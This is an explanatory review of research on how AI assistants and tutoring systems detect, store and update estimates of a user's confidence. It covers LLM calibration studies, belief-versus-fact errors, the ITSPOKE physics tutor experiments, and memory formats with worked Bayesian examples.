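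None of these people had stated a probability, so the researchers derived one from each rating's rank. A rating higher than 80% of the others became 0.8, which they treated as the person's certainty that they liked their partner, or were satisfied, "more than would occur by chance". This measures uncertainty only loosely, because someone who is quite sure they liked their partner an average amount gets about 0.5, and so might someone who can't decide.

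Seven chat models, from Gemma 7B to GPT-4o, read the conversations, reasoned step by step and rated the speaker's certainty from 1 to 10. (The eighth model in the study converted text into numerical features for separately trained predictors.) Divided by ten, the raw ratings missed by an average of 45 percentage points, far worse than guessing the average for everyone. Sicilia and Alikhani therefore rescaled them:

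rescaled prediction = α × raw prediction + β

They chose the α and β that best fitted 100 examples, applied them to other conversations, and set any result below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. For example, if α is 0.2 and β is 0.4, raw predictions of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.58 and 0.46. This corrects predictions that are too extreme or consistently too high. As long as α is positive, it keeps the predictions in the same order, so it can't improve a model's judgement of which speaker was surer.

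Rescaling cut the average error to 22 points. The predictions then explained 1.5% of the variance on average and 7.5% at best, where 0% is no better than always guessing the average and 100% is perfect. Even at 7.5%, an assistant that adapted its replies to these estimates would mostly be responding to noise. If guessing the average gives a typical error of 25 points, explaining 7.5% of the variance reduces it only to about 24.

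The models explained an average of 4.2% of the variance for the bookings, 2.0% for the negotiations and 0.5% for the strangers. Sicilia and Alikhani suggest that customers have a reason to say what they want, while negotiators hide it and strangers may be superficially polite. The booking ratings also came from onlookers, whose impressions may be easier to match than a participant's private feelings. The task was hard for people too, as the strangers' own guesses about how much their partners liked them explained only 2.7% of the variance after the same rescaling. The low scores therefore partly reflect how little the conversations revealed.

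Averaging ten step-by-step answers improved some of the smaller models. Adding the speaker's age, sex, race and education to the prompt helped the larger ones slightly, raising GPT-4o from 2.2% to 3.3% on the negotiations and strangers' conversations combined. An assistant that used these details would judge a user's doubt partly by the demographic groups they belong to.

The models did worst on false uncertainty (P − p). Here, P came from how much one stranger thought the other liked them, and p from how much the other actually did. When the models estimated P and p and subtracted, none beat guessing the average, even after rescaling. Sicilia and Alikhani suspect that the errors in the two estimates compound. Training a separate predictor on both estimates at once raised the variance explained to only 0.3% on average. The visa rule is easier in one respect, because an assistant can get p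 from the official notice and only has to infer P.

Nobody seems to have repeated these tests on 2026 models. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), a study of how models track what people believe, leaves uncertainty to later work. The closest newer evidence is about preferences. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, with users whose preferences were settled, uncertain or revised. The models wrote suitable replies less often when preferences were uncertain or revised, and they picked a suitable approach from a list more often than they used one in their own replies. Commercial models led downloadable ones by 4.2 points when preferences were settled and by 16.9 when they were uncertain. Better models therefore seem to adapt better to unsure users, but the test did not include estimating how unsure a user was.

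### When a model answers the fact instead of the belief

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested models with prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, because the question is about what the user believes. But when X was false, models tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging the belief.

The problem is much smaller when the belief is someone else's. According to Nature Asia, models released since GPT-4o were only 1.6% less accurate on false beliefs than on true ones when the prompt began "Mary believes that…", compared with 15.5% for older models. Newer models can therefore keep a false belief separate from the facts, but less reliably when the user holds it.

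*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) repeated the test on ten models with downloadable weights, using 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 points lower on false claims than on true ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and 49 with "I am certain", so both weaker and stronger wording widened it. With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was instead 14 points higher on false claims. That fits models checking facts, because a user who doubts a false claim is right.

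The larger models had less trouble when users gave their confidence as a number. When users said they were "0% confident" to "80% confident" in a claim, the five largest models were right at least 73% of the time, whether or not the claim was true. When users said they were "100% confident", the models' accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 percentage points. An assistant is thus most likely to lose track of a user's belief when the user is certain and wrong, which is also when a correction will surprise them most.

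Nguyen and Salim also examined the models' written reasoning. About 43% of a sample consisted mainly of checking whether the claim was true. On false claims, answers reached this way were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for other kinds of reasoning. To test whether checking caused the errors, the researchers added an instruction forbidding it. Average accuracy on false claims for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain" then rose from 48% to 81%, so the models were able to report the belief but had been judging the claim instead. An instruction requiring checking lowered accuracy to 37%.

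It would make more sense for an assistant to note "user thinks March, not sure" and then look up the rule than to follow a general ban on fact-checking, since the visa user wants to know if March is wrong. Nguyen and Salim tested only single messages and no closed commercial models, so it is unclear how well an instruction to do this would work in a long conversation or with the assistants most people use.

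### How a model represents its user's expertise

A model can also encode an impression of its user that doesn't show in its replies. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) measured one such impression, the user's apparent expertise, in three small models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B). Each layer of these models represents each word or piece of a word as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations.

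Fuentes and Mueller wrote one set of sentences that an expert might say, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another for novices, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They averaged the activations for each set at a middle layer and subtracted one average from the other:

e = average expert activations − average novice activations

The result, e, is a direction that leads from novice to expert. To score a new message, they took the activations h at its last word or punctuation mark and projected them onto that direction, which means measuring how far along it they lie:

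expertise score = (h · e) / ‖e‖

Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (4, 3) for experts and (1, −1) for novices. Then e is (3, 4), which has length 5. A message with activations (2, 1) scores (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2, between the novice average of −0.2 and the expert average of 4.8.

The researchers tested whether the direction affects what a model writes, because a score like this could merely reflect the wording of the example sentences. They added a multiple of e to the model's activations while it answered, a technique called steering. Adding it made answers harder to read, as measured by sentence length and vocabulary, and subtracting it made them easier. The score also rose when users mentioned a job relevant to their question. Together these results are good evidence that the direction carries information about expertise and that the models can use it to adjust how difficult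 their answers are.

The score also changed with facts about the user unrelated to competence. Fuentes and Mueller added short self-descriptions to 2,000 questions about 20 occupations. Adults scored higher than children, as they should. But Gemma-2-2B also produced higher scores for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian ones, while Gemma-2-9B produced high scores for low-income, Hispanic and Black users. The racial differences may not be robust, because the paper describes them in its text but the caption of its main chart reports no significant differences by race or gender. The difficulty of the answers changed with income but hardly changed with race or gender. When users also named a relevant occupation, the differences in score generally shrank in two of the three models.

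In a second experiment, the models decided whether to hire candidates for an IT job from 111 CVs, with names changed to suggest different races and genders. Steering Gemma-2-2B towards expertise raised the share it hired from 50% to 75%, and steering it the other way lowered the share to 25%. Without steering, hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of a model's outputs can miss biases in its internal representations, which might surface in other circumstances. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often scored higher than successful ones, so the score does not measure competence alone.

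None of this measures doubt about a single claim. An immigration lawyer may be unsure whether the rule changed in March, while a first-time applicant who read the notice this morning is certain. A single expertise score for the whole visa message also couldn't separate doubt about the March date from doubt about moving. Researchers could try to build a direction for doubt in the same way, from pairs such as "I'm sure it was March" and "I'm not sure it was March". They would have to compare its scores with the confidence users report when asked, because the direction might detect only the words "not sure", which experts also use to be polite. They should also check whether users who report the same confidence get different scores when they mention different incomes or jobs.

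## Detecting and answering uncertainty in spoken tutoring

A student who says "gravity" after a long pause and with a rising pitch is probably less sure of the answer than one who says it immediately in a level voice. Between 2006 and 2014, Diane Litman and Kate Forbes-Riley of the University of Pittsburgh ran a series of experiments on ITSPOKE, a physics tutoring program that detected such differences and adjusted its replies accordingly. The series is unusually complete because one team detected students' uncertainty, responded to it and measured whether the students learned more.

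ITSPOKE asks questions aloud about everyday physics, such as which forces act on a man after he lets go of his keys. The students were at college but had never taken college-level physics. In the main experiments they took a test, worked through five problems with the tutor and then took a matching test. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each student achieved:

learning gain = (second score − first score) / (100 − first score)

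A student who goes from 50% to 75% has a learning gain of 50%.

### Why a right answer can still need an explanation

A tutoring program that checks only whether answers are right will accept a lucky guess and move on. Forbes-Riley and Litman, in *Student Uncertainty*, start from the idea of a "learning impasse", a point where a student is stuck and so has an opportunity to learn. Wrong answers are signs of an impasse, and so are right answers that the student doubts, which made up about 20% of all impasses in the team's early recordings.

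The later paper *Using Performance Trajectories to Analyze the Immediate Impact of User State Misclassification* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2011) ranks the four combinations of correctness and certainty by severity. The last column shows how the adaptive version of ITSPOKE replied to each.

| Answer | Student sounds | Impasse | Tutor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Sure | Most severe | Correction and explanation |
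| Wrong | Unsure | Less severe | Correction and explanation |
| Right | Unsure | Least severe | "Right", then an explanation |
| Right | Sure | None | "Right", then the next question |

The ranking puts confident mistakes first, on the assumption that students have to notice an impasse before they can resolve it. The ordinary version of the tutor already explained wrong answers, so the adaptive version differed only in how it treated students who were right but unsure.

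Students whose average impasse was less severe learned more. This only partly supports the ranking, since students who give fewer wrong answers would be expected to learn more anyway. In the early recordings, students who were more often confident but wrong learned less (a correlation of −0.40). The correlation for right but unsure answers was similar, at −0.37, but not statistically significant.

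### From a student's voice to the tutor's reply

The detector learned from recordings that a trained annotator had labelled answer by answer. To check such labels, researchers have a second person label some of the same answers and compute Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between the two for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In one comparison, two annotators agreed on how certain the student sounded for 90% of answers. Most answers sounded certain, so they would have agreed on about 69% by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.68. In another comparison, kappa was 0.62 for uncertainty and 0.85 for correctness, so trained listeners agree much more on whether a student is right than on whether the student is sure.

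The labels also record how sure a student sounds, which may not be how sure the student feels. Pon-Barry and Shieber found in *Assessing Self-awareness and Transparency when Classifying a Speaker's Level of Certainty* that listeners' judgements often differed from speakers' own ratings. They report in *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech* (2011) that speakers often rated themselves less certain than they sounded. A detector trained to match listeners' judgements may therefore miss doubt that speakers would admit if asked.

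A speaker's pitch, loudness and timing all vary with how certain they are. In *Prosodic manifestations of confidence and uncertainty in spoken language*, Pon-Barry (2008) found that some of these changes occur around the word or phrase the speaker is unsure of. This could help a voice assistant tell which part of a message the user doubts, which typed hedges leave unclear. If the visa user's voice wavers on "March" but not on "visa rule", they probably doubt the month.

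ITSPOKE processed each answer in several steps. A speech recogniser turned the recording into text, and a second program compared the text with the expected answer to decide whether it was right. Meanwhile, a classifier estimated whether the student was uncertain, using pitch, loudness, pauses, the recognised words, the question and the student's gender. It was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds the results into a score s, and converts the score into a probability:

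probability of uncertainty = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of −1.4 gives about 20%. Because gender was one of the features, a man and a woman who gave the same answer in the same way could receive different labels.

If a student answered "gravity" and sounded unsure, the adaptive tutor said "Right" and explained that gravity is the only force acting on the man, that it is also called his weight, and that it is always present near the earth. The ordinary version said "Right" and went straight to the next question.

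Human tutors did not offer an obvious model for responding to uncertainty. In *Using Bigrams to Identify Relationships Between Student Certainness States and Tutor Responses*, Forbes-Riley and Litman analysed 128 sessions between one human tutor and 14 students. The tutor gave explicit positive feedback about as often when students sounded uncertain (23% of turns) as when they sounded certain (25%), but after only 9% of neutral turns. Neutral turns probably got less praise partly because some were only "mm-k" and contained no answer to praise.

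### Experiments with a hidden human

An automatic tutor can fail by missing a student's doubt or by responding to it in a way that doesn't help. Researchers test the response separately with the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person listens and judges whether the student is uncertain, and the program then replies.

In an earlier experiment, in 2006, Heather Pon-Barry and colleagues tested another tutor, a program that taught shipboard damage control and looked for three signs of uncertainty: hedges, fillers such as "um", and slow responses. According to Forbes-Riley and Litman, it paraphrased right answers that sounded unsure and, after wrong ones, reminded students of something they had already discussed. Students learned significantly more when the tutor gave these fuller replies after every answer, but not when it gave them only after answers it had judged uncertain. The fuller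 replies may therefore have been useful without any detection of uncertainty. A fair test of detection has to compare explanations given when students are unsure with the same explanations given at random.

Litman and Forbes-Riley's first hidden-human experiment compared three versions of the tutor among 60 students. All three explained wrong answers. One did only that, one also explained right answers that sounded unsure, and one also explained a random 15% of right answers. Students learned about equally from all three. The researchers suspected that a single problem lasting 20 to 25 minutes was too short to show a difference.

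In 2007 they ran another experiment, with 81 students and five problems. *Examining the Impacts of Dialogue Content and System Automation on Affect Models* (Drummond and Litman, 2011) describes the four versions of the tutor. The two controls were again an ordinary tutor and one that gave explanations after randomly chosen right answers. A "simple" adaptation followed right but unsure answers with the same explanation or follow-up questions as wrong ones. A "complex" adaptation also changed how it presented the material, depending on the combination of correctness and certainty in the student's answer.

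Only students given the simple adaptation learned more than the others. They also did better than the students who received explanations at random, so the benefit seems to have come from explaining at the right moment. Forbes-Riley and Litman (2011), in *Designing and evaluating a wizarded uncertainty-adaptive spoken dialogue tutoring system*, say that theirs was the first study they knew of to show that responding to uncertainty can improve learning from a computer tutor.

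*Adapting to Multiple Affective States in Spoken Dialogue* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2012) reports an average learning gain of 38% for 21 students who used the non-adaptive tutor and 65% for 19 students who used the simple adaptation in a later experiment. The difference was highly significant (p = 0.001). The two groups had similar scores on the first test, but they took part in separate experiments, so the 27-point gap is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

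The benefit also varied by student. Forbes-Riley and Litman (2009), in *A user modeling-based performance analysis of a wizarded uncertainty-adaptive dialogue system corpus*, found that women learned best from one of the adaptive versions, while men learned no more from either. Splitting 81 students by version and sex leaves about ten per group, so this difference could easily be due to chance. They also found that students who knew less physics learned best from one adaptive version but preferred the other, so choosing a version by satisfaction ratings could have given these students the less effective one.

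### What happened when software did the listening

In 2008 the team replaced the hidden person with software and gave 72 students either the simple adaptation or one of the two controls. Forbes-Riley and Litman (2011) report in *Benefits and challenges of real-time uncertainty detection and adaptation* that the adaptive version did better than both controls, but the difference was significant only for some students. Their 2012 paper reports that automatic adaptation improves learning, without mentioning this restriction.

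The main weakness was that the software detected only about 20% of the uncertain answers. Its certainty labels matched the annotator's on 80.3% of answers, but labelling every answer "certain" would have scored about 79%, because only about a fifth of answers were uncertain. To trigger the extra explanation, the software also had to classify the answer as right, which it did for about 80% of right answers. If the two kinds of error were independent, only about 16% of right but uncertain answers triggered the explanation.

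Errors in speech recognition could also make the tutor's reply misleading. One student said, correctly but hesitantly, that the man and his keys had the same velocity. The recogniser garbled the sentence, and the software classified the answer as wrong and certain. The tutor began its reply with "Actually", as if correcting a mistake, and then explained what the student had just said.

Part of the problem was that the detector had been trained on the 2007 recordings, in which a person listened to the students. Drummond and Litman later trained new detectors on different recordings and tested them all on the same 53 students from the automatic version. They scored each detector by averaging the share of uncertain answers and the share of certain answers it labelled correctly, so guessing would score 50%. Training on 6,561 answers from 2007 gave 54.6%. Training on 1,911 answers from the first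 users of the automatic tutor gave 60.5%, and combining the two sets gave 68.3%. The smaller set from the automatic tutor therefore produced a better detector than the larger 2007 set, although the researchers did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

Forbes-Riley and Litman also examined how each kind of error affected the student's next answer. They used a measure called transition likelihood, which shows how much more often one state follows another than its overall frequency would predict:

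L = [P(next state | current state) − P(next state)] / [1 − P(next state)]

If 20% of all answers are right but unsure, and the share rises to 40% after a particular state, L is (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.25. An L of zero means the current state makes no difference to how likely the next one is.

When the tutor detected a student's doubt about a right answer and explained the answer, the student tended to remain unsure on the next question, whether or not they got it right. When the tutor missed the doubt, all four combinations of correctness and certainty were about equally likely on the next question. In one example, a student hesitantly gave the correct speed of a falling object after one second, 9.8 metres per second. The tutor missed the hesitation and asked for the speed a second later, and the student confidently repeated 9.8. Another student gave the same hesitant answer, received the explanation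 and then said 18.6. The right answer was 19.6, but this student had understood that the speed increases every second.

Unneeded explanations may also do harm. Students who were right and sure usually stayed that way if the tutor moved on, but this pattern disappeared when the tutor mistook them for unsure and gave an explanation. The researchers suggest that some of these students stopped paying attention. In both cases, though, the evidence of harm is the lack of a significant difference between the four possible next states, which could also result from having too few answers to detect one.

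It is therefore unclear how readily a tutor should offer an explanation. Over the whole session, missed doubt reduced learning and unneeded explanations did not, which supports explaining whenever the student might be unsure. The answer-by-answer results support more caution. Forbes-Riley and Litman conclude that the detector has to catch more of the doubt without raising more false alarms, since changing the threshold alone would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

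Staying unsure for a while may help students learn. Among the 24 students who used the adaptive version, those who more often went straight from a correct but unsure answer to a correct and sure one after an explanation tended to learn less overall (a correlation of −0.46). The researchers think continued doubt keeps students thinking. They checked several correlations in this small group, so the result needs to be replicated.

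### The feeling of another's knowing

Psychologists call a person's sense of whether they know something the "feeling of knowing". A listener's sense of whether someone else knows something, based on cues such as pauses and intonation, is the "feeling of another's knowing". In *Spoken Tutorial Dialogue and the Feeling of Another's Knowing*, Litman and Forbes-Riley (2009) used the 2007 recordings to test whether the accuracy of this feeling predicts learning.

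For each student, they compared how sure the hidden listener thought the student was with whether the answer was right. An average student's results would look roughly like this for 100 answers:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sounded sure | a = 68 | b = 9 |
| Sounded unsure | c = 11 | d = 12 |

The researchers summarised each student's table in two ways:

Harmann coefficient = [(a + d) − (b + c)] / (a + b + c + d)

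gamma = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

The Harmann coefficient is the share of answers on which certainty and correctness match minus the share on which they don't, which here is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Gamma measures discrimination, or how well sounding sure separates right answers from wrong ones, and is about 0.78 here. Both measures range from −1 to 1.

The Harmann coefficient had a correlation of 0.42 with scores on the second test, and gamma 0.36, after controlling for scores on the first. The share of answers that sounded uncertain did not predict learning. Students thus tended to learn more when their doubt fell on wrong answers rather than right ones, so an assistant that only counted how often its user hesitated could infer little about how much that user was learning.

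The same person judged every student, so differences between students mostly reflect how well their voices signalled what they knew, even though the name suggests a skill of the listener. The share of right answers predicted learning better than either measure, with a correlation of 0.52. It also directly affects the Harmann coefficient, because students usually sound sure, so how sure they sound matches whether they are right more often when they get more answers right. Adding the coefficient to the share of right answers and the first test score still improved the prediction.

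Forbes-Riley reports in *Metacognition and Learning in Spoken Dialogue Computer Tutoring* that three of four measures of metacognition still predicted learning when software labeled the students' speech, even though its labels were noisy. But nobody in these studies trained students to judge their own knowledge better, so the correlations don't show that such training would help them learn more.

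### Adding disengagement

A student can also sound flat or hurried because they have stopped trying. The team called this disengagement. Their examples include answering in a monotone, being sarcastic and singing the word "gravity". In the 2008 recordings, annotators marked 16% of answers as disengaged and 21% as uncertain. A quarter of the uncertain answers were also disengaged, so a longer explanation may be the wrong response to some of them.

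Forbes-Riley, Litman and colleagues (2012) built a classifier for student disengagement in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Evaluation of an Automatic User Disengagement Detector*. The most useful cue was the pause before the answer, and pauses shorter than a quarter of a second suggested disengagement. A quick reply may therefore come from a student who knows the answer or from one who didn't think about it. Counts of automatically detected disengagement explained 9% of the variation in learning gain, and adding automatically detected uncertainty raised this to 15%. With human labels, adding uncertainty did not explain any more of the variation.

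The team then made the tutor respond to disengagement too, for example by showing a progress chart after a right answer and asking an easier question after a wrong one. In the hidden-human test of 38 students, those who received both adaptations gained 58% and those who received only the uncertainty adaptation gained 65%, but the difference was not significant. Motivation rose slightly among the students who were disengaged most often. Among the other students, it rose in the group without the new responses and fell slightly in the group with them.

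A fully automatic test followed in 2014. Litman and Forbes-Riley (2014), in *Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System that Detects and Adapts to User Affective* *States*, assigned 67 students to one of three versions, with these average learning gains:

| Tutor responds to | Men | Women | Men and women, weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 38.7% | 54.6% | 46.6% |
| Correctness and disengagement | 62.2% | 40.6% | 51.4% |
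| Correctness, disengagement and uncertainty | 58.8% | 47.5% | 53.2% |

The overall differences were not significant. The last column also makes the version that responded to uncertainty look better than it should, because that group had 16 women and only 7 men. If every student counts equally, the two adaptive versions are almost level, at 50.4% and 50.9%. Men learned significantly more when the tutor responded to disengagement, and responding to uncertainty as well did not help them further. Differences among women were not significant, although their highest average came from the version that responded to neither state.

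Neither automatic experiment reproduced the 2007 benefit across all students. The 2014 test couldn't isolate the effect of responding to uncertainty, because no version responded to uncertainty alone. In one finding, only women benefited from the uncertainty adaptation, and in a later one, only men benefited from the disengagement adaptation. These two findings are too little evidence to justify treating the sexes differently.

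### What a general assistant could borrow

ITSPOKE's designers wrote every question and knew the right answers in advance, but an assistant that hears "March, I think" can't tell whether the user is right until it finds the official notice. Once it has the notice, the tutor's method works well. If March is right, a user who was already sure needs only a "yes", but for one who sounded doubtful, the assistant can also read out the sentence that confirms the date.

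The method is less useful for working out whether the user wants to move. The assistant could still notice hesitation, but it couldn't match the user to any row of the tutor's table.

The goals also differ, since students may benefit from staying unsure while they work something out, but someone filling in a form wants to know the month. Test scores after a lesson are a poor guide to whether the person filling in the form got the right help.

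Detection will probably be harder outside a physics lesson. ITSPOKE's classifier had the question the student was answering as an input, and small changes between versions of the tutor seem to have made it less accurate. A general assistant has to handle any subject, often in a single exchange. Comparing a person's speech with their own earlier speech should transfer better. The disengagement detector, for example, measured each student's pitch and pauses against their first answer, so it did not classify habitually slow speakers as hesitant.

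Speech recognition has improved greatly since 2014, which should prevent errors like the garbled answer about the keys. But even with better transcripts, listeners still disagree about who sounds unsure, and people don't always sound as unsure as they feel. The law also limits inferring emotion from voice in schools. If the visa user hesitates over "March", a voice assistant could simply ask whether they are sure of the month.

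## Storing and updating an estimate of the user's confidence

Suppose the visa user says "March, I think", leaves, and comes back a week later. The assistant can pick up where it stopped only if it recorded how sure the user was. The format matters because some formats lose the user's doubt altogether.

### Five formats

| Format | Example | What it can express | Cost | Can the user inspect it? |
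|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | "March: unsure" | Which side of a line the user is on | Almost none | Yes, at a glance |
| One probability | "81% likely to be unsure" | Gradual change as evidence arrives | Someone has to decide how much each cue counts | Yes, with some explanation |
| Distribution over probabilities | "Credence near 0.6, probably between 0.4 and 0.8" | The estimate and how well the assistant knows it | The most computation and the most assumed figures | In principle, but few people could read it |
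| Written note | "Thinks March, from a forum post, hasn't checked" | Reasons, sources and exceptions | A model has to write and reread it, and may change the meaning | Yes, and they can correct it |
| Conversation only | Nothing stored | Whatever the model infers on rereading | Rereading a history that keeps growing | They can see the messages but not the estimate |

If an assistant stores a distribution over the user's possible credences instead of a single probability, it can take into account how sure it is of its estimate. Suppose one user typed "60" when the assistant asked about March, while another gave only a vague hint, for which 0.6 is the middle of a wide range. If the assistant stored only 0.6 for both, it would have no basis for updating the two estimates differently. Suppose instead that it considers three possible credences, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. For the first user it puts 90%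 on 0.6 and 5% on each of the others, and for the second it puts a third on each. Both users then write "pretty sure", which we will assume people write 10%, 30% and 60% of the time at those three levels. The average rises from 0.60 to 0.62 for the first user and to 0.75 for the second.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes an ideal assistant of this kind for recommending flights. It starts with a distribution over what the user might care about and revises it each time it sees which flight the user prefers. The paper also examines language models doing the same task. Their beliefs about the user are not written down anywhere, so the researchers had to decode them from the networks' activations, which someone chatting with an assistant can't do. They used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to the activations.

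A system can also attach probabilities to written notes. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) presents a system that keeps several descriptions of what a user may need. After each message, a language model calculates how likely a person with each need would be to send it, and the system converts the results into a probability for each description. For the visa user, the descriptions might be "wants the date confirmed" and "wants help deciding whether to move".

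The main danger with notes is that a model can drop the user's hedges when it condenses the conversation. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, a casual remark that someone called Alice had been promoted. Both stored it as a flat fact about her access rights in all ten trials, while a store that kept the original wording never did. Hedged notes also led to fewer wrong approvals. When a note falsely stated that Alice was an administrator, five models wrongly approved 81% of access requests. When it said she was "probably" one, two Claude models approved none and the other three models approved 24% to 40%. In the same way, "thinks it was March" could become "the rule changed in March", and a later reply would present the user's guess to them as a fact.

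### A worked update

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the user is unsure after the assistant notices a cue:

P(unsure | cue) = P(cue | unsure) × P(unsure) / [P(cue | unsure) × P(unsure) + P(cue | sure) × P(sure)]

All the numbers in this example are invented. Before the user writes anything, the assistant puts the probability that they are unsure about March at 0.30. It assumes that people write "I think" 60% of the time when unsure and 30% of the time when sure. After "I think it changed in March", the probability is

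0.6 × 0.30 / (0.6 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.70) = 0.18 / 0.39 = 0.46

The user then adds "didn't it?" If people use a tag question like this 50% of the time when unsure and 10% when sure, the probability becomes

0.5 × 0.46 / (0.5 × 0.46 + 0.1 × 0.54) = 0.81

Now take a habitual hedger, who writes "I think" 70% of the time when unsure and 65% when sure. The same first message gives

0.7 × 0.30 / (0.7 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.70) = 0.32

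The estimate has barely moved from 0.30. How far it moves depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 2 for the ordinary user and about 1.08 for the habitual hedger. An assistant could learn a person's rates only from messages where it also knew how sure the person was, for instance because it had asked. Until it has such messages, it has to use average rates across people.

### Cues that occur together

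The update from 0.46 to 0.81 is correct only if a tag question is as informative after "I think" as it is alone. That is doubtful, because a polite person may use both out of habit. Suppose the tag appears in 60% of unsure users' messages that contain "I think" and 30% of sure users'. These rates are compatible with the overall rates of 50% and 10% above if sure users who add a tag nearly always write "I think" too. The ratio for the tag is then 2 instead of 5, and the estimate rises only to 0.63.

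Repetition causes the same error. If the user writes "I think" in five messages about March and the assistant treats each as fresh evidence, its estimate goes from 0.30 to 0.93, although the user may simply have a favourite phrase. The safest remedy is to measure how often cues occur in combination. A cruder one is to shrink all the evidence by a factor α between 0 and 1:

log-odds after = log-odds before + α × sum of log[P(cue | unsure) / P(cue | sure)]

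Log-odds are the logarithm of P(unsure) / P(sure), so each cue adds to them instead of multiplying. The result is the original 0.81 when α = 1 and about 0.63 when α = 0.6.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested this correction on a program that forecasts world events from web searches, where articles often repeat one another. A language model rated how typical each batch of search results would be if the event were going to happen and if it weren't, and the program used the ratio of the two ratings as evidence. The best α was never above 0.35. When the model rated each batch without seeing the earlier evidence, the best α was 0.05, which almost completely ignores the evidence. These values are rough because Murphy chose them on the same 80 questions used to score them, but they suggest that an assistant should not multiply a model's guesses about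 what each hedge means.

### What an entry should record

The visa user needs one entry for the date and another for the move. Here the user has also asked about rents abroad.

| Field | The date | The move |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The rule changed in March | The user leans towards moving |
| Estimate | Credence 0.6 | Weak; no number |
| Source | Stated: typed "60" when asked | Inferred from two questions about rents |
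| Date | 2 November | 9 November |
| What would change it | Reading the official notice | The user saying what they want |

Without the source field, the assistant might mistake its own guess about the rents for something the user had told it. *VISAGENT* (2026), a voice assistant design, therefore stores stated preferences in a separate memory from those it infers from repeated choices. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how AI agents can document their work, recommends also storing each entry's supporting evidence and update history. The assistant can then withdraw a conclusion if its evidence no longer holds, such as when the user explains that they were asking about rents for a friend.

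The estimate also needs a clear label, since the user's confidence is easy to confuse with the system's confidence in its estimate. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that watches a person's computer use and writes statements about the person, each with a confidence score that a model initially sets from 1 to 10. *Deep Personalization* (2026) adapts that system's instructions and defines the score as the strength of the evidence. "Unsure about March, confidence 9" would therefore mean that the system is nearly certain the user is unsure, but a program that mistook the 9 for the user's own confidence would conclude that the user is nearly certain about March.

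### Systems that track users

Lee, Abbas and colleagues (2026) built *MAESTRO*, an assistant for booking cinema tickets that classifies a user's preferences as hard or soft by their wording. Words such as "must", "only" and "need" mark a hard preference, and words such as "prefer", "ideally" and "want" mark a soft one. GPT-5.4 extracts the preferences from each message and records which booking steps they affect. The assistant hides options that break a hard preference, and for a soft one it reorders the options or highlights the best. It treats ambiguous cases as soft, which is a sensible default because wrongly reordering a list is less of a nuisance than wrongly hiding a film.

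When a preference changes, *MAESTRO* updates the record and reverses decisions based on the old preference. For example, if a user gives up on seeing a film in IMAX, the assistant reopens the combinations it had ruled out for lack of an IMAX showing. An assistant that tracks doubt similarly needs to link each estimate to the decisions based on it. If the visa user turns out to be sure about March, it should also drop any explanation it planned because of their doubt.

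In an experiment with 33 students, bookings made with *MAESTRO* left fewer hard preferences unmet than bookings made with an ordinary chat assistant (p = 0.047). The success rate and completion time did not differ significantly. The two assistants also had different screen layouts, so the memory may not explain all of the improvement. Lee and colleagues did not test the memory's accuracy separately. The students acted out written scenarios that used "need" for hard preferences and "prefer" for soft ones, which probably made the preferences easier to sort than if people had used their own words.

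Hard and soft describe how much a preference matters, not how sure the user is of it. A person can be certain that they mildly prefer an aisle seat. The visa user may care enormously about the decision to move and still not know what they want, so neither category fits.

*HabitusMem*, by Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), stores written notes with four fields: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the situations it applies to, and its status. The status can be active, superseded by a newer preference, or retracted because the user asked the assistant to stop using it. A small language model rereads the history with each request and writes only the notes relevant to that request. The notes contain no probabilities, so another model has to judge from the evidence field whether a preference is based on one remark or twenty.

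### Systems that track the world

Two other designs do store probabilities, but they estimate facts about the world, so their results are only indirect evidence about tracking users.

In Murphy's forecasting program, the model keeps a written record of a probability, a confidence level, evidence on each side and open questions, and rewrites it after every search. Murphy scored forecasts as 100 × (1 − √average Brier score), so answering 50% every time earns 50. On about 400 questions, keeping the record raised the score from 70.2 to 73.2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 2.0 points with Gemini 3 Flash, but GPT-5.4 did no better with it. Murphy tested explicit Bayesian updating on 80 questions. The model scored 70.4 when it wrote down a new probability itself and 65.7 with the best version of Bayes' rule, which depends on accurate likelihoods and here used ones that a model had guessed.

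The written probabilities were also unstable. In one run forecasting whether an atlas website would start showing the name "Gulf of America", the probability rose from 5% to 65% after the model looked up a single page. It later fell to 28% when the model reconsidered the evidence it already had, without any new search results. Five runs on this question ended far apart, and Murphy averages several runs for this reason. If an assistant rewrites its estimate of the user's confidence after every message, the estimate could swing in the same way even when the user's confidence hasn't changed.

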